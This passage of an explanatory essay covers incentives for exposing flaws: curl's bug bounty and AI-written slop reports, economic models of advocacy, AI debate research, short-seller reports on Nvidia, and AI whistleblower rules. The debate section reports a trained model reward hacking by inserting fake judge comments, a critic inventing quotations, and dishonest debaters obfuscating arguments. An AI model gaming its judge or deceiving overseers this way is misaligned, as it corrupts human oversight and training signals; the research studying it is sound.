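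A holding period for short sellers alone would also treat them more harshly than people who talk prices up. A promoter who buys a share, praises it and then sells to followers harms those who buy at the inflated price. US prosecutors already apply the half-truth theory to people who talk prices up as well as down, and Left's Nvidia trade is one example. Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Conviction Is a Social Media Securities Fraud Signal* (2026) describes two more. In *SEC v. Gallagher*, a civil jury found a trader liable for promoting penny stocks on Twitter while secretly selling them. In *United States v. Constantinescu*, an appeals court revived criminal charges against traders accused of misleading their followers about their own trades. The professors' petition dealt only with short sales.

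### Bounty farming

Bug bounties attract a cheaper kind of abuse, in which people send in many weak or invented reports, hoping that one earns a reward. In the earlier formula, *p* is tiny but so is *C*. If an AI system can write a plausible report for $1, and one in 100 earns $1,000, the sender makes an average of $9 per report, while the sponsor has to pay someone to read all 100.

This happened to curl, a free program for transferring data that is installed perhaps 30 billion times in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. It opened its bounty in April 2019. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, who posts online as bagder, published a count after six years:

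| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed security flaw | 78 |
| Ordinary bug | 104 |
| Marked as "AI slop" | 11 |
| Not applicable for other reasons | 327 |
| Total | 520 |

Over those six years, 15% of reports were real security flaws, but the rate was already falling, and from the start of 2025 it was below 5%. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure* and related posts, blames a flood of AI-written reports, some sent by people who apparently believed them. He also complains of people who argued at length that a trivial bug was critical but never helped to fix it. The reports were long, and disproving one could take hours.

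The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg suspects that the money was a large part of the problem. But HackerOne, which hosted the programme, told him that reports to comparable projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or fallen slightly, so the money can't be the whole explanation.

Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 February that fewer reports had arrived in the first weeks without a bounty, though some were still AI slop. He could not tell whether removing the reward had caused the drop, because curl had also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Curl moved back to HackerOne in March but still paid no bounties.

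Then the reports increased again, but most were now careful. AI tools had improved, and people were using them to find real problems with no prospect of a reward. By the middle of the year, curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025. Many still described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. In one week in April, only one of seven reports was a confirmed security flaw, according to Stenberg. Even so, by 12 June he had 18 confirmed flaws waiting for the next release, and 12 had already been a record for the project. He was spending nearly all his working time on security reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. The project then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*.

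Ending the bounty therefore removed the reward for inventing flaws, but it did not keep the workload down for long.

### When triage costs more than the flaws are worth

Suppose an engineer needs four hours to check each report, at $100 an hour. The sponsor pays $1,000 for each real flaw and saves $5,000 by finding it early. The table uses these invented figures to show what 100 reports are worth at curl's two rates of confirmed flaws.

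| | 15% confirmed | 5% confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the flaws found | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Rewards | −$15,000 | −$5,000 |
| Triage | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |
| Result | +$20,000 | −$20,000 |

The programme breaks even when the share of reports confirmed as flaws equals the cost of triaging a report divided by the net value of a flaw (its value minus the reward). Here that is 400 ÷ 4,000, or 10%. If only 5% of reports were confirmed, doubling their number would double the loss. Raising the reward would increase the loss unless it attracted better reports, because a higher reward also makes farming more profitable.

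In curl's case, a separate fund called the Internet Bug Bounty paid the rewards, while the project's own team did the triage. With no rewards to pay, the team in this example would break even if only 8% of reports were real, but at 5% it would still lose $15,000. A donor who pays for the rewards but not the triage can leave a project worse off.

### Whom the remedies keep out

Any barrier that stops farmers will also stop some people with real findings:

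| Remedy | Whom it stops | Who else stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for every report | People who send many reports with little chance of success | Volunteers, and people who cannot easily pay from abroad |
| Refundable deposit | People whose reports usually fail | People who lack spare cash or distrust the adjudicator |
| Reputation threshold | Owners of new or poorly rated accounts | First-time finders |
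| Invitation-only access | Everyone the sponsor does not know | An outsider who comes across a flaw by chance |
| Bans and penalties | Repeat offenders who keep the same identity | Beginners who fear punishment for an honest mistake |

Stenberg considered charging a fee but decided that dropping the bounty was better. International payments, refunds and complaints would have made more work for the team, and a fee would have kept out some people with real flaws to report. He has not ruled out a fee.

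A refundable deposit is fairer than a fee because only people whose reports fail lose money. With a reward *R* and a deposit *D*, sending a report pays if

*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

A deposit of $11, forfeited if the report is rejected, is enough to make submitting a report unprofitable for a bounty farmer with a 1% chance of winning $1,000. Someone with a 50% chance would still expect to make almost $500. If the deposit had to cover the full $400 cost of triage, it would put off everyone with less than a 29% chance of success. That would exclude many sincere people, since even in curl's better years only about 15% of reports described a real security flaw. A sponsor who keeps forfeited deposits also profits from rejecting valid reports, so the money should go to someone else.

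Reputation thresholds cost the reporter no money, but they keep out newcomers, a few of whom were very productive after Google raised its top reward. A low threshold does little if people can easily open new accounts, which is also how pseudonymous authors escape a bad record. Stenberg found HackerOne's reputation system insufficient, and wants to be able to set a minimum account age and limit how many reports each account can send.

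Invitation-only programmes limit the work of sorting reports, and Google's cloud event shows that they can produce valuable ones. But Maillart and colleagues found that each hunter soon runs out of flaws to find, so a sponsor that never invites new people will receive fewer and fewer reports.

Penalties work best where the offender cannot easily change identity. The SEC can permanently bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards, and the short seller Andrew Left faces prison. The curl project can only ban accounts and mock their owners in public, and it does both. The mockery may also frighten off a student who has found a real flaw but isn't sure of it.

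A sponsor could combine these remedies by asking for a small deposit only from people who have never sent a valid report, and limiting each of them to one open report at a time. A newcomer who found a real flaw would get the deposit back, while someone farming the reward would need a new deposit for every new account. This would have done little for curl in the summer of 2026, when there was no reward to farm and many of the reports were good. The team needed more people to handle them, and Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to pay for that.

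## When paying opposing sides reveals more truth

Deposits and bans discourage exaggeration, but they also discourage people with something real to report. Courts instead let a prosecutor press the case against a defendant hard, because a defence lawyer will answer it. Economists have worked out when two biased parties tell a judge more than one neutral investigator would, and in 2018 AI researchers proposed a similar arrangement for AI systems.

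### What silence gives away

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies what a judge can learn from people who want a particular decision. In the model, these people can hide facts but cannot invent them.

Suppose a company sells a machine that scored between 1 and 10 on a safety test. The company may prove the score, say nothing or say something vague but true, such as "at least 5". A sceptical buyer assumes the lowest score that fits the statement, or a 1 if the company says nothing. If the machine scored 7 and the company says "at least 5", the buyer assumes a 5, so the company does better to prove the 7. The same reasoning applies to every score above 1, so the buyer learns the true score from a single biased party.

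For this to work, the company has to know the score, and the buyer has to know that the company knows it and which way the company would want to mislead. The buyer must also be able to trust the proof. Wirecard never produced bank statements for its trust accounts, so a sceptical investor could have assumed that the accounts were empty. But Wirecard also forged documents to show that the money existed, which the model assumes can't happen. Vaccari (2023) points out that people can often misreport information at a reasonable cost.

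A less sophisticated judge learns only what somebody shows them, so one interested party can mislead the judge by leaving things out. A second party with the opposite interest is some protection, because a fact that hurts one side usually helps the other. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises Milgrom and Roberts as arguing that conflicting interests make an unsophisticated judge more likely to receive the information. But the second party has to know the fact too, and short sellers could not see Wirecard's bank balance, though they had every reason to reveal it.

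### Why one investigator can cost more than two advocates

Milgrom and Roberts' parties already have their facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask how to pay people to go and find them.

Suppose a government can support nuclear power, support coal or keep its current policy. A search for evidence in favour of either fuel costs the investigator *K* and succeeds with probability *q*. The government supports a fuel if it sees evidence for only that fuel. If it sees evidence for both or neither, it keeps its current policy. It can base the investigator's pay on its decision but not on the evidence, because nobody can describe in advance what the evidence will look like. Some lawyers are paid in a similar way, earning a fee only if they win.

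The government could hire one neutral investigator to search both sides and pay a wage *w* whenever either fuel wins. It should pay nothing if the policy stays the same, since that would reward an investigator who did no work. Suppose the investigator has already searched for evidence on nuclear power. Searching on coal as well earns the wage if the nuclear search failed and the coal search succeeds, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*). But if both searches succeed, which has probability *q*², the second one cancels a wage that the investigator would otherwise have received. The second search is worthwhile only if

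*q*(1 − *q*)*w* − *q*²*w* ≥ *K*, or *w* ≥ *K* ÷ (*q*(1 − 2*q*))

Alternatively, the government could hire two advocates, one for each fuel, and pay each of them only if that fuel wins. An advocate wins when his own search succeeds and the other one fails, so the wage only has to be

*w* = *K* ÷ (*q*(1 − *q*))

With *q* = 0.3 and *K* = 10, the neutral investigator needs a wage of 83.3 and receives it 42% of the time, so the expected bill is 35. Each advocate needs 47.6 and receives it 21% of the time, so the expected bill for both is 20, which equals the cost of the two searches. The government pays the neutral investigator the extra 15 so that he will risk spoiling his own result.

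The gap widens as evidence becomes easier to find:

| Chance that a search succeeds | Expected bill, one neutral investigator | Expected bill, two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5 | 20 |
| 30% | 35 | 20 |
| 40% | 60 | 20 |
| 50% or more | No wage is high enough | 20 |

*The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) sets out an early version of the model with the same wage for the advocates. The neutral investigator's wage follows from the payoffs in the paper. Tirole also notes that a lone investigator never searches both sides if the chance of success is above one half.

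Laboratory subjects behaved roughly as this theory predicts. Hoppe and Kusterer (2011), in *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*, gave them two tasks in which effort on one reduced the chance of success in the other. Subjects put effort into both tasks significantly less often when one person was responsible for both than when two people had one task each.

The advocates' advantage disappears if the government can pay directly for evidence. Tirole shows that it could then offer a single investigator *K* ÷ *q* for each piece, or 33.3 in this example, and again expect to pay 20 in total. A bug bounty works similarly, because a company can define in advance what counts as a security flaw. Opposing advocates are more useful when nobody can define in advance what counts as evidence.

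Timing also affects how much the government must pay. If searching takes a while and one advocate finds evidence early, the other can only hope for a draw, which pays nothing, and may give up. To keep both working, the government would have to pay for draws, and so pay more than the searches cost. Beniers and colleagues suggest letting one advocate search first and the other respond. The government can then pay the second advocate for forcing a draw if the first search succeeded, or for winning if it failed. This removes the excess pay if each side has only half the time to search. If both have the full time, the decision takes longer and some excess pay remains, though less than when they search at the same time.

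### When adversarial procedure works badly

An advocate who finds evidence for the other side will normally keep quiet about it. This does no harm in the example, where each advocate looks for one kind of evidence and has the same chance of finding it. In a real dispute, one side may hold the only copy of a document that helps the other. Courts can order that side to hand it over, but a judge without this power may never hear of it.

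Advocates also need similar resources. Suppose there is good evidence on both sides, so the right decision is to change nothing. A rich advocate has a 60% chance of finding the evidence for one side, and a poor one has a 20% chance of finding the evidence for the other. The rich side wins wrongly 48% of the time and the poor side 8% of the time, so the judge decides correctly only 44% of the time. Demougin and Deffains find in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that adversarial trials achieve a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But how much each side can spend on an investigation depends mainly on its wealth. An inquisitorial trial, in which the court investigates, can be better overall because the state controls the whole budget.

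The economist Gordon Tullock objected that adversarial trials waste effort, because both sides investigate the same facts and one of them is spending money to mislead the court. Dewatripont and Tirole avoid this objection in their model by assuming that the two sides look for different evidence. Tullock's objection is stronger when, for example, each side hires its own accountant to examine the same ledger.

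Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who investigates personally with one who listens to the two parties. The adversarial procedure is strictly better in his model, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. One reason to expect this is that a party's silence can be informative. If a company would almost certainly have a receipt for a genuine payment and doesn't produce it, the arbitrator can count that against the company. An arbitrator who searches for the receipt personally and doesn't find it learns less. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested Shin's idea in the laboratory by comparing decisions under the two procedures when no decisive fact had come out.

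Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, are less favourable to advocates. In their model, the parties are better informed than an inquisitor, but each shows the court only its most favourable evidence, while the inquisitor averages all the evidence it gathers. Suppose five experts estimate a loss at $10 million, $11 million, $12 million, $13 million and $54 million. The parties present the lowest and the highest, and a judge who averages those two gets $32 million, while the average of all five is $20 million. Extreme evidence can distort the result less if the parties know enough to gather many more estimates than an inquisitor could. Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither procedure is always better.

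### Short sellers have an opponent but no judge

A company and the short seller attacking it are like two advocates, each trying to persuade investors. The short seller makes money if investors accept its case and the share price falls. If the company replies with equally good evidence, the price may recover, and the short seller would then have spent money on research without profiting from it.

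However, no judge decides between a short seller and a company. Investors cannot order the company to open its files or question its managers under oath, and many will sell just because they expect others to sell. The company usually has more money than the short seller and always has better access to the evidence. No one sets the short seller's reward to match the cost of the search.

The theorems therefore apply only in part. They give some reason to expect a public fight between a company and a short seller to bring out facts that both can find and document, such as whether an office is empty. They give little reason to expect it to bring out facts that only the company knows. Qui tam suits fit the theory better, because a court hears both sides and can demand documents. The scientific project ERROR also pays both sides, the reviewer and the authors.

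Hunterbrook is closer to the neutral investigator, because its fund can profit from good news about a company as well as bad. But once its reporters have found a serious flaw in a company, they would weaken their own fund's trade by looking for equally strong evidence in the company's favour. A short seller has the same problem, but its readers know to expect one side of the story.

### Debate between AI systems

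Companies train AI models partly by having people or other models rate their answers. This works poorly when the raters can't tell whether an answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The winner receives the reward, so each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

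A debate can help a judge who could never do the work alone. Suppose Alice claims to know how many of a million records are valid, and Bob says her number is wrong. Alice must split the records in half and give a number for each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the new numbers must be wrong too, and Bob chooses which one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single record, which the judge can check.

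Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power can decide every problem in PSPACE, a large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all such problems. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to look at very little of the debate. For a calculation with a billion basic steps, the judge would need to read at most about 33 bits, or yes-or-no entries.

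### Arguments too tangled to refute

Bob wins the dispute about the records because he knows which half of Alice's count is false. In many disputes he would know only that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into many difficult ones. If one of 100 steps is false and Bob can't tell which, he has to guess, and he will usually challenge a sound step and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without any prompting in an earlier experiment. A company that spreads its business over hundreds of subsidiaries can put a short seller in a similar position.

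*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice must pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way. If neither can find the flaw, Bob can assign low probabilities to Alice's claims, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Bob therefore wins on average, and he needs only about as much computing power as Alice.

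The drawback is that Alice can lose with a correct argument. Suppose her argument has 100 independent steps and fails if any one of them is false. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99%, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if she can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. A programmer could do this by supplying many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one test matter little. If no stable argument exists, the judge rejects a claim that may be true. This is the safer mistake when the alternative is to reward a false one. (The main theorem in an earlier draft contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and fixed.)

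### How well the judges do

In the experiments that first made debate look promising, the debaters knew things the judge did not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two AI models argue about a text the judge could not read. Debate raised weaker AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76% and human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. But much of this gain may have come from debaters quoting the text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that the benefits were smaller and less consistent when judges had the same information as the debaters.

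Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with "consultancy", in which the first model argues for its solution without a critic. Debate raised the judge's score for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, and made no difference in the other two.

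Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs where debate did not help, neither condition held. Five pairs are too few to prove a rule, but both conditions make sense for human judges too. An investor who checks none of a short seller's report gains little from it. Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

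Debate also helps human judges, though they remain far from reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one statement (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The judges in the debates started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief.

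When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance.

The style of an argument can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved judgments towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. A typical trick may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed at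 least one AI judge's verdict. Only one side used tricks in any debate, so it is unclear how far the effects would cancel out if both did.

### Training an AI critic

In actual training, debaters would have thousands of chances to discover what sways the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind by training a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it inserted fake comments from the judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

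The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and so did the model's solutions. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program that knew the answers gave the rewards. Without a critic, the model's accuracy fell after its peak. Developers who don't have the right answers can't tell when to stop training, so sustained accuracy matters more than a slightly higher peak.

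The critic showed the same bias as other paid adversaries. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded only when solutions were rejected, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out missing steps but also quibbled about the wording of the problem. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Adding a round for the solver to reply made that judge's verdicts more accurate, whereas replies made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

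In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long objections, because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though it also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their judge worked on mathematics, where each answer is either right or wrong, and they expect a judge to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions of value or opinion.

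## Short reports and insider tips about AI companies

Short sellers have begun to investigate the companies behind the AI boom. Their most prominent target is Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models. On 13 May 2026 the US short seller Culper Research (2026) announced a short position in Nvidia, then the world's most valuable company, and accused it of misleading investors about its dependence on China. Six months later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal involving a woman named in the report, but he returned to the job 11 days later.

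### Culper's case against Nvidia

In April 2025 the US effectively banned sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Jensen Huang then said several times that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero. He also denied that chips were being smuggled into the country. In November 2025 he said Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion", according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp*, which reprints Culper's summary.

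Culper claimed that Chinese demand still accounted for over 20% of Nvidia's AI computing revenue in the 2026 fiscal year. It said that some of the chips were smuggled into China and others went to companies in Southeast Asia that served Chinese customers. Its main example was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that it called Nvidia's largest buyer in the region. Nvidia had said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, but Culper replied that such a company could still be funded with Chinese money.

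It followed that money through public records. Megaspeed's balance sheet grew from $33 million to $3.0 billion during 2024, almost entirely because of $2.9 billion in deposits from a source Megaspeed did not name. Megaspeed passed a similar sum to its subsidiaries, including one in Malaysia called Speedmatrix. Malaysian filings showed that Speedmatrix had pledged its whole business as collateral to a Singapore company, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Singaporean filings showed that Apex belonged to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which had lent it $4.2 billion.

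The evidence for the 20% figure was weaker. It included analysts' estimates of Nvidia's earlier exposure to China and a guess of "20% to 40%" by an unnamed former employee. An anonymous source also claimed that Megaspeed had installed dummy servers in a data centre to hide that it had moved the real ones.

### What later events confirmed

In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies suspected Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, of passing information to Beijing, which China denies. It also reported that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, and in November that the two had had an affair. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) recounts that he apologised to staff for being unfaithful to his wife, without naming anyone, and resigned on 12 November after reports of another affair,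 with an executive who reported to him.

Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still set to testify before Congress next week* (2026). The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex the same day over concerns that they might divert chips. A week later, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) described 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals, worth $13.3 billion.

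| Culper's claim in May 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alibaba financed Megaspeed | Largely borne out. Megaspeed's records list deals with Apex, including a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion |
| Jensen Huang was unusually close to Alice Huang | Supported by later press reports, which Reuters could not verify |
| Alice Huang still ran Megaspeed | Disputed. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 |
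| Megaspeed diverted servers | Still alleged. The records do not show hardware reaching China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| China drove over 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue | Unproven. The records do not identify who used the computing power |

Hong (2026) points out in *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* that Culper did not claim the two Huangs were having an affair. Culper's summary also did not accuse her of spying or mention relationships with Nvidia's staff. The scandal that removed Jensen Huang was therefore mostly about things Culper had not alleged.

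Even the best-supported claim does not prove that anyone broke the law. Until recently, Chinese companies could use advanced chips in overseas data centres through arrangements that US rules did not fully cover. Alibaba says it never diverted chips in violation of the restrictions. Nvidia's statement that it had left China might also be literally true of its direct sales, but investors would have learned little from it about how much revenue depended on Chinese customers.

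According to *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, police found too little evidence to show that Huang had committed offences over false declarations about servers, but concluded that she had knowingly played down her role at Megaspeed. They are still investigating the company. US prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a target, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

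### How much the short seller added

Officials had suspected Megaspeed long before Culper published. Singapore's police opened their investigation in February 2025. US investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records that May, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list a month later, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Faces Shareholder Suit as Congress Schedules Huang Interview* (2026). Nvidia had therefore stopped selling to Megaspeed about five months before Jensen Huang said, in November 2025, that it had found no diversion. This doesn't show that he lied, because a company can drop a customer on suspicion alone, but investors would probably have wanted to know that the sales had stopped.

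The US Commerce Department halted its inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to *New York Times* reporting described by Stanciuc (2026). Culper published the trail from Megaspeed to Alibaba, using publicly available records. Within three weeks, a letter to Nvidia posted by the Senate Banking Committee cited the 20% figure to challenge Jensen Huang's denials. In November, reporters at Singapore's *Business Times* also traced the financing through the Singapore and Malaysian companies (Cheong and Liang, 2026).

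By mid-November Nvidia's shares had fallen 27.9% from their May peak. A seller who had shorted $5 million of shares at the peak would have made about $1.4 million before costs. But the price fell partly because of the scandal, and US share indexes reached seven-month lows that same month. Culper has not said what it earned. It warned in its disclaimer that it was likely to trade immediately after publishing, so it may have closed its short position long before November.

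### AMD and Cerebras

A week after Jensen Huang's resignation, Hunterbrook, the newsroom with its own hedge fund, published an article claiming that Nvidia's competitor AMD "has its own China problem" and had kept selling products there in violation of US export controls, according to Baystreet.ca's *Advanced Micro Devices Hit By Short Seller Report*. AMD's shares fell 8% that day, 19 November. The fall is poor evidence that the allegation is true, because the whole market was weak that day and investors had just watched a similar accusation damage Nvidia.

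Culper had meanwhile disclosed a short position in Cerebras Systems, another AI chip maker, on 28 October, two weeks before its quarterly results were due, according to EconoTimes' *Culper Research Discloses Short Position in Cerebras Systems* (2026). A disclosed position shows only that the seller expects the price to fall.

All three targets make hardware. The reports on Nvidia and AMD are about where the chips went and who paid for them, which an investigator can check against customs records and company filings. Neither report tested how accurate or safe an AI model is.

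### False claims about what AI can do

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for false claims to use AI, or exaggerated claims about what it can do. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had said it used clients' data to train an algorithm that picked investments, but the SEC found that it had not. SEC examiners had uncovered the problem during a routine inspection. Both fines were too small to have earned a whistleblower an award.

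In a larger case, the US start-up Nate said that its app used AI to complete purchases on shopping websites. In 2022 the technology news site *The Information* reported that people were doing much of the work by hand. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. They alleged that workers in the Philippines had made the purchases and that the app had automated practically none of them. Nate was a private company, so nobody could have sold its shares short.

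The Evolv Technologies case is closer to a test of accuracy. The listed US company sold scanners that it said used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects such as keys. IPVM, a trade publication that tests security equipment and is funded by subscriptions, disputed those claims for years. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine, so there was no money from which to reward whoever had proved the claims false.

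### What changes when an AI developer lists its shares

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at about $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026), which valued the company at more than $1.3 trillion. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) calls Anthropic the first exclusively AI company to go public, which suggests that its rival OpenAI was still private.

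A listing lets short sellers bet against the company, although few shares may be available to borrow at first. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering amounts to about 980 million shares, or roughly 7% of the company. Employees and early investors usually have to wait some months before they can sell their shares.

A listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. US securities law already covers private share sales, which is why prosecutors could charge Nate's founder. But if a prospectus contains a false statement that matters to investors, people who buy shares in the public offering can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. To sue over later statements, shareholders have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Nvidia now faces a proposed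 shareholder suit, and California's attorney general has asked whether it misled investors about China (Stanciuc, 2026).

These rules can apply to false claims about safety. Suppose a developer states in its prospectus that it tests every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, but it released one untested. Investors might well consider the missing test important, because an incident could lead to lawsuits or a ban. General warnings only partly protect the company. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which makes it hard for investors to complain later that they weren't told of the danger. But a company can still mislead investors by warning that a problem might occur when it knows the problem already has.

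### Insiders get protection but rarely payment

Outsiders can question a public model as often as they like, but they cannot see whether its developer skipped a test or ignored a bad result. For this, employees are the natural source. Three recent measures address them directly:

| Measure | What it does for staff | Pays a reward? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Bans retaliation against safety staff who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law | No | In effect since January 2026 |
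| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Would ban retaliation against employees and contractors who report AI dangers or violations | No | Introduced in May 2025. Lapses in early January 2027 unless enacted first |
| EU AI Office reporting channel | Lets people report breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously | No | Open since November 2025. EU protection against retaliation covers such reports from August 2026 |

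SB 53 also forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the employee who proves the statement false gets none of it. The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The federal bill would cover more people, and a worker sacked for reporting could claim reinstatement and double back pay, but it would not offer a reward for reporting.

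The older US programmes pay for reports of a safety problem only if it is also a fraud on investors or the government. An employee who told the SEC about the untested model would qualify if the false prospectus led to a large enough penalty. An employee could sue under the False Claims Act if the developer had sold the model to a government agency after falsely certifying that it had passed a test the contract required.

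Companies can also discourage tips through contracts, although SEC rules forbid them to obstruct reports to the agency. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had made staff sign agreements that waived their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make disclosures.

### Harm to users that shareholders barely feel

A false claim about an AI model can do great harm even when a short seller would profit too little from exposing it to bother. Suppose a developer worth $1.3 trillion says its model gets 2% of medical questions wrong, when the true figure is 6%. If people rely on it for 10 million medical questions a year, they receive 400,000 more wrong answers than the claimed rate implies.

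If exposing this cost the developer $500 million in lost business, its shares should fall by about 0.04%. A seller with the $5 million position from the earlier example would make about $1,900 on the trade, having spent $300,000 on research and lawyers. To break even, the seller would need a position of $780 million. Shareholders' lawyers would also find it hard to bring a case, because a fall that small is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading.

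The price would fall much further if regulators took the model off the market or large customers left. A short seller might then profit from testing the model, but would be betting on how regulators and customers react as well as on the error rate. The company's size matters even more. If the developer were worth $1 billion, the same $500 million loss would halve its share price, and the seller would gain $2.5 million for exposing the same 400,000 wrong answers.

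## Bounties for flaws in AI models

The sponsor of a bounty chooses the reward, so a bounty can pay someone for exposing a flaw that would barely move a developer's share price. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer bounties for flaws in their AI products. These bounties mostly cover attacks on the software around a model and ways to bypass its safeguards. Someone who proved that a model gives wrong medical answers three times as often as its developer claims would usually earn nothing from these programs.

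### Why a model's flaws are hard to define

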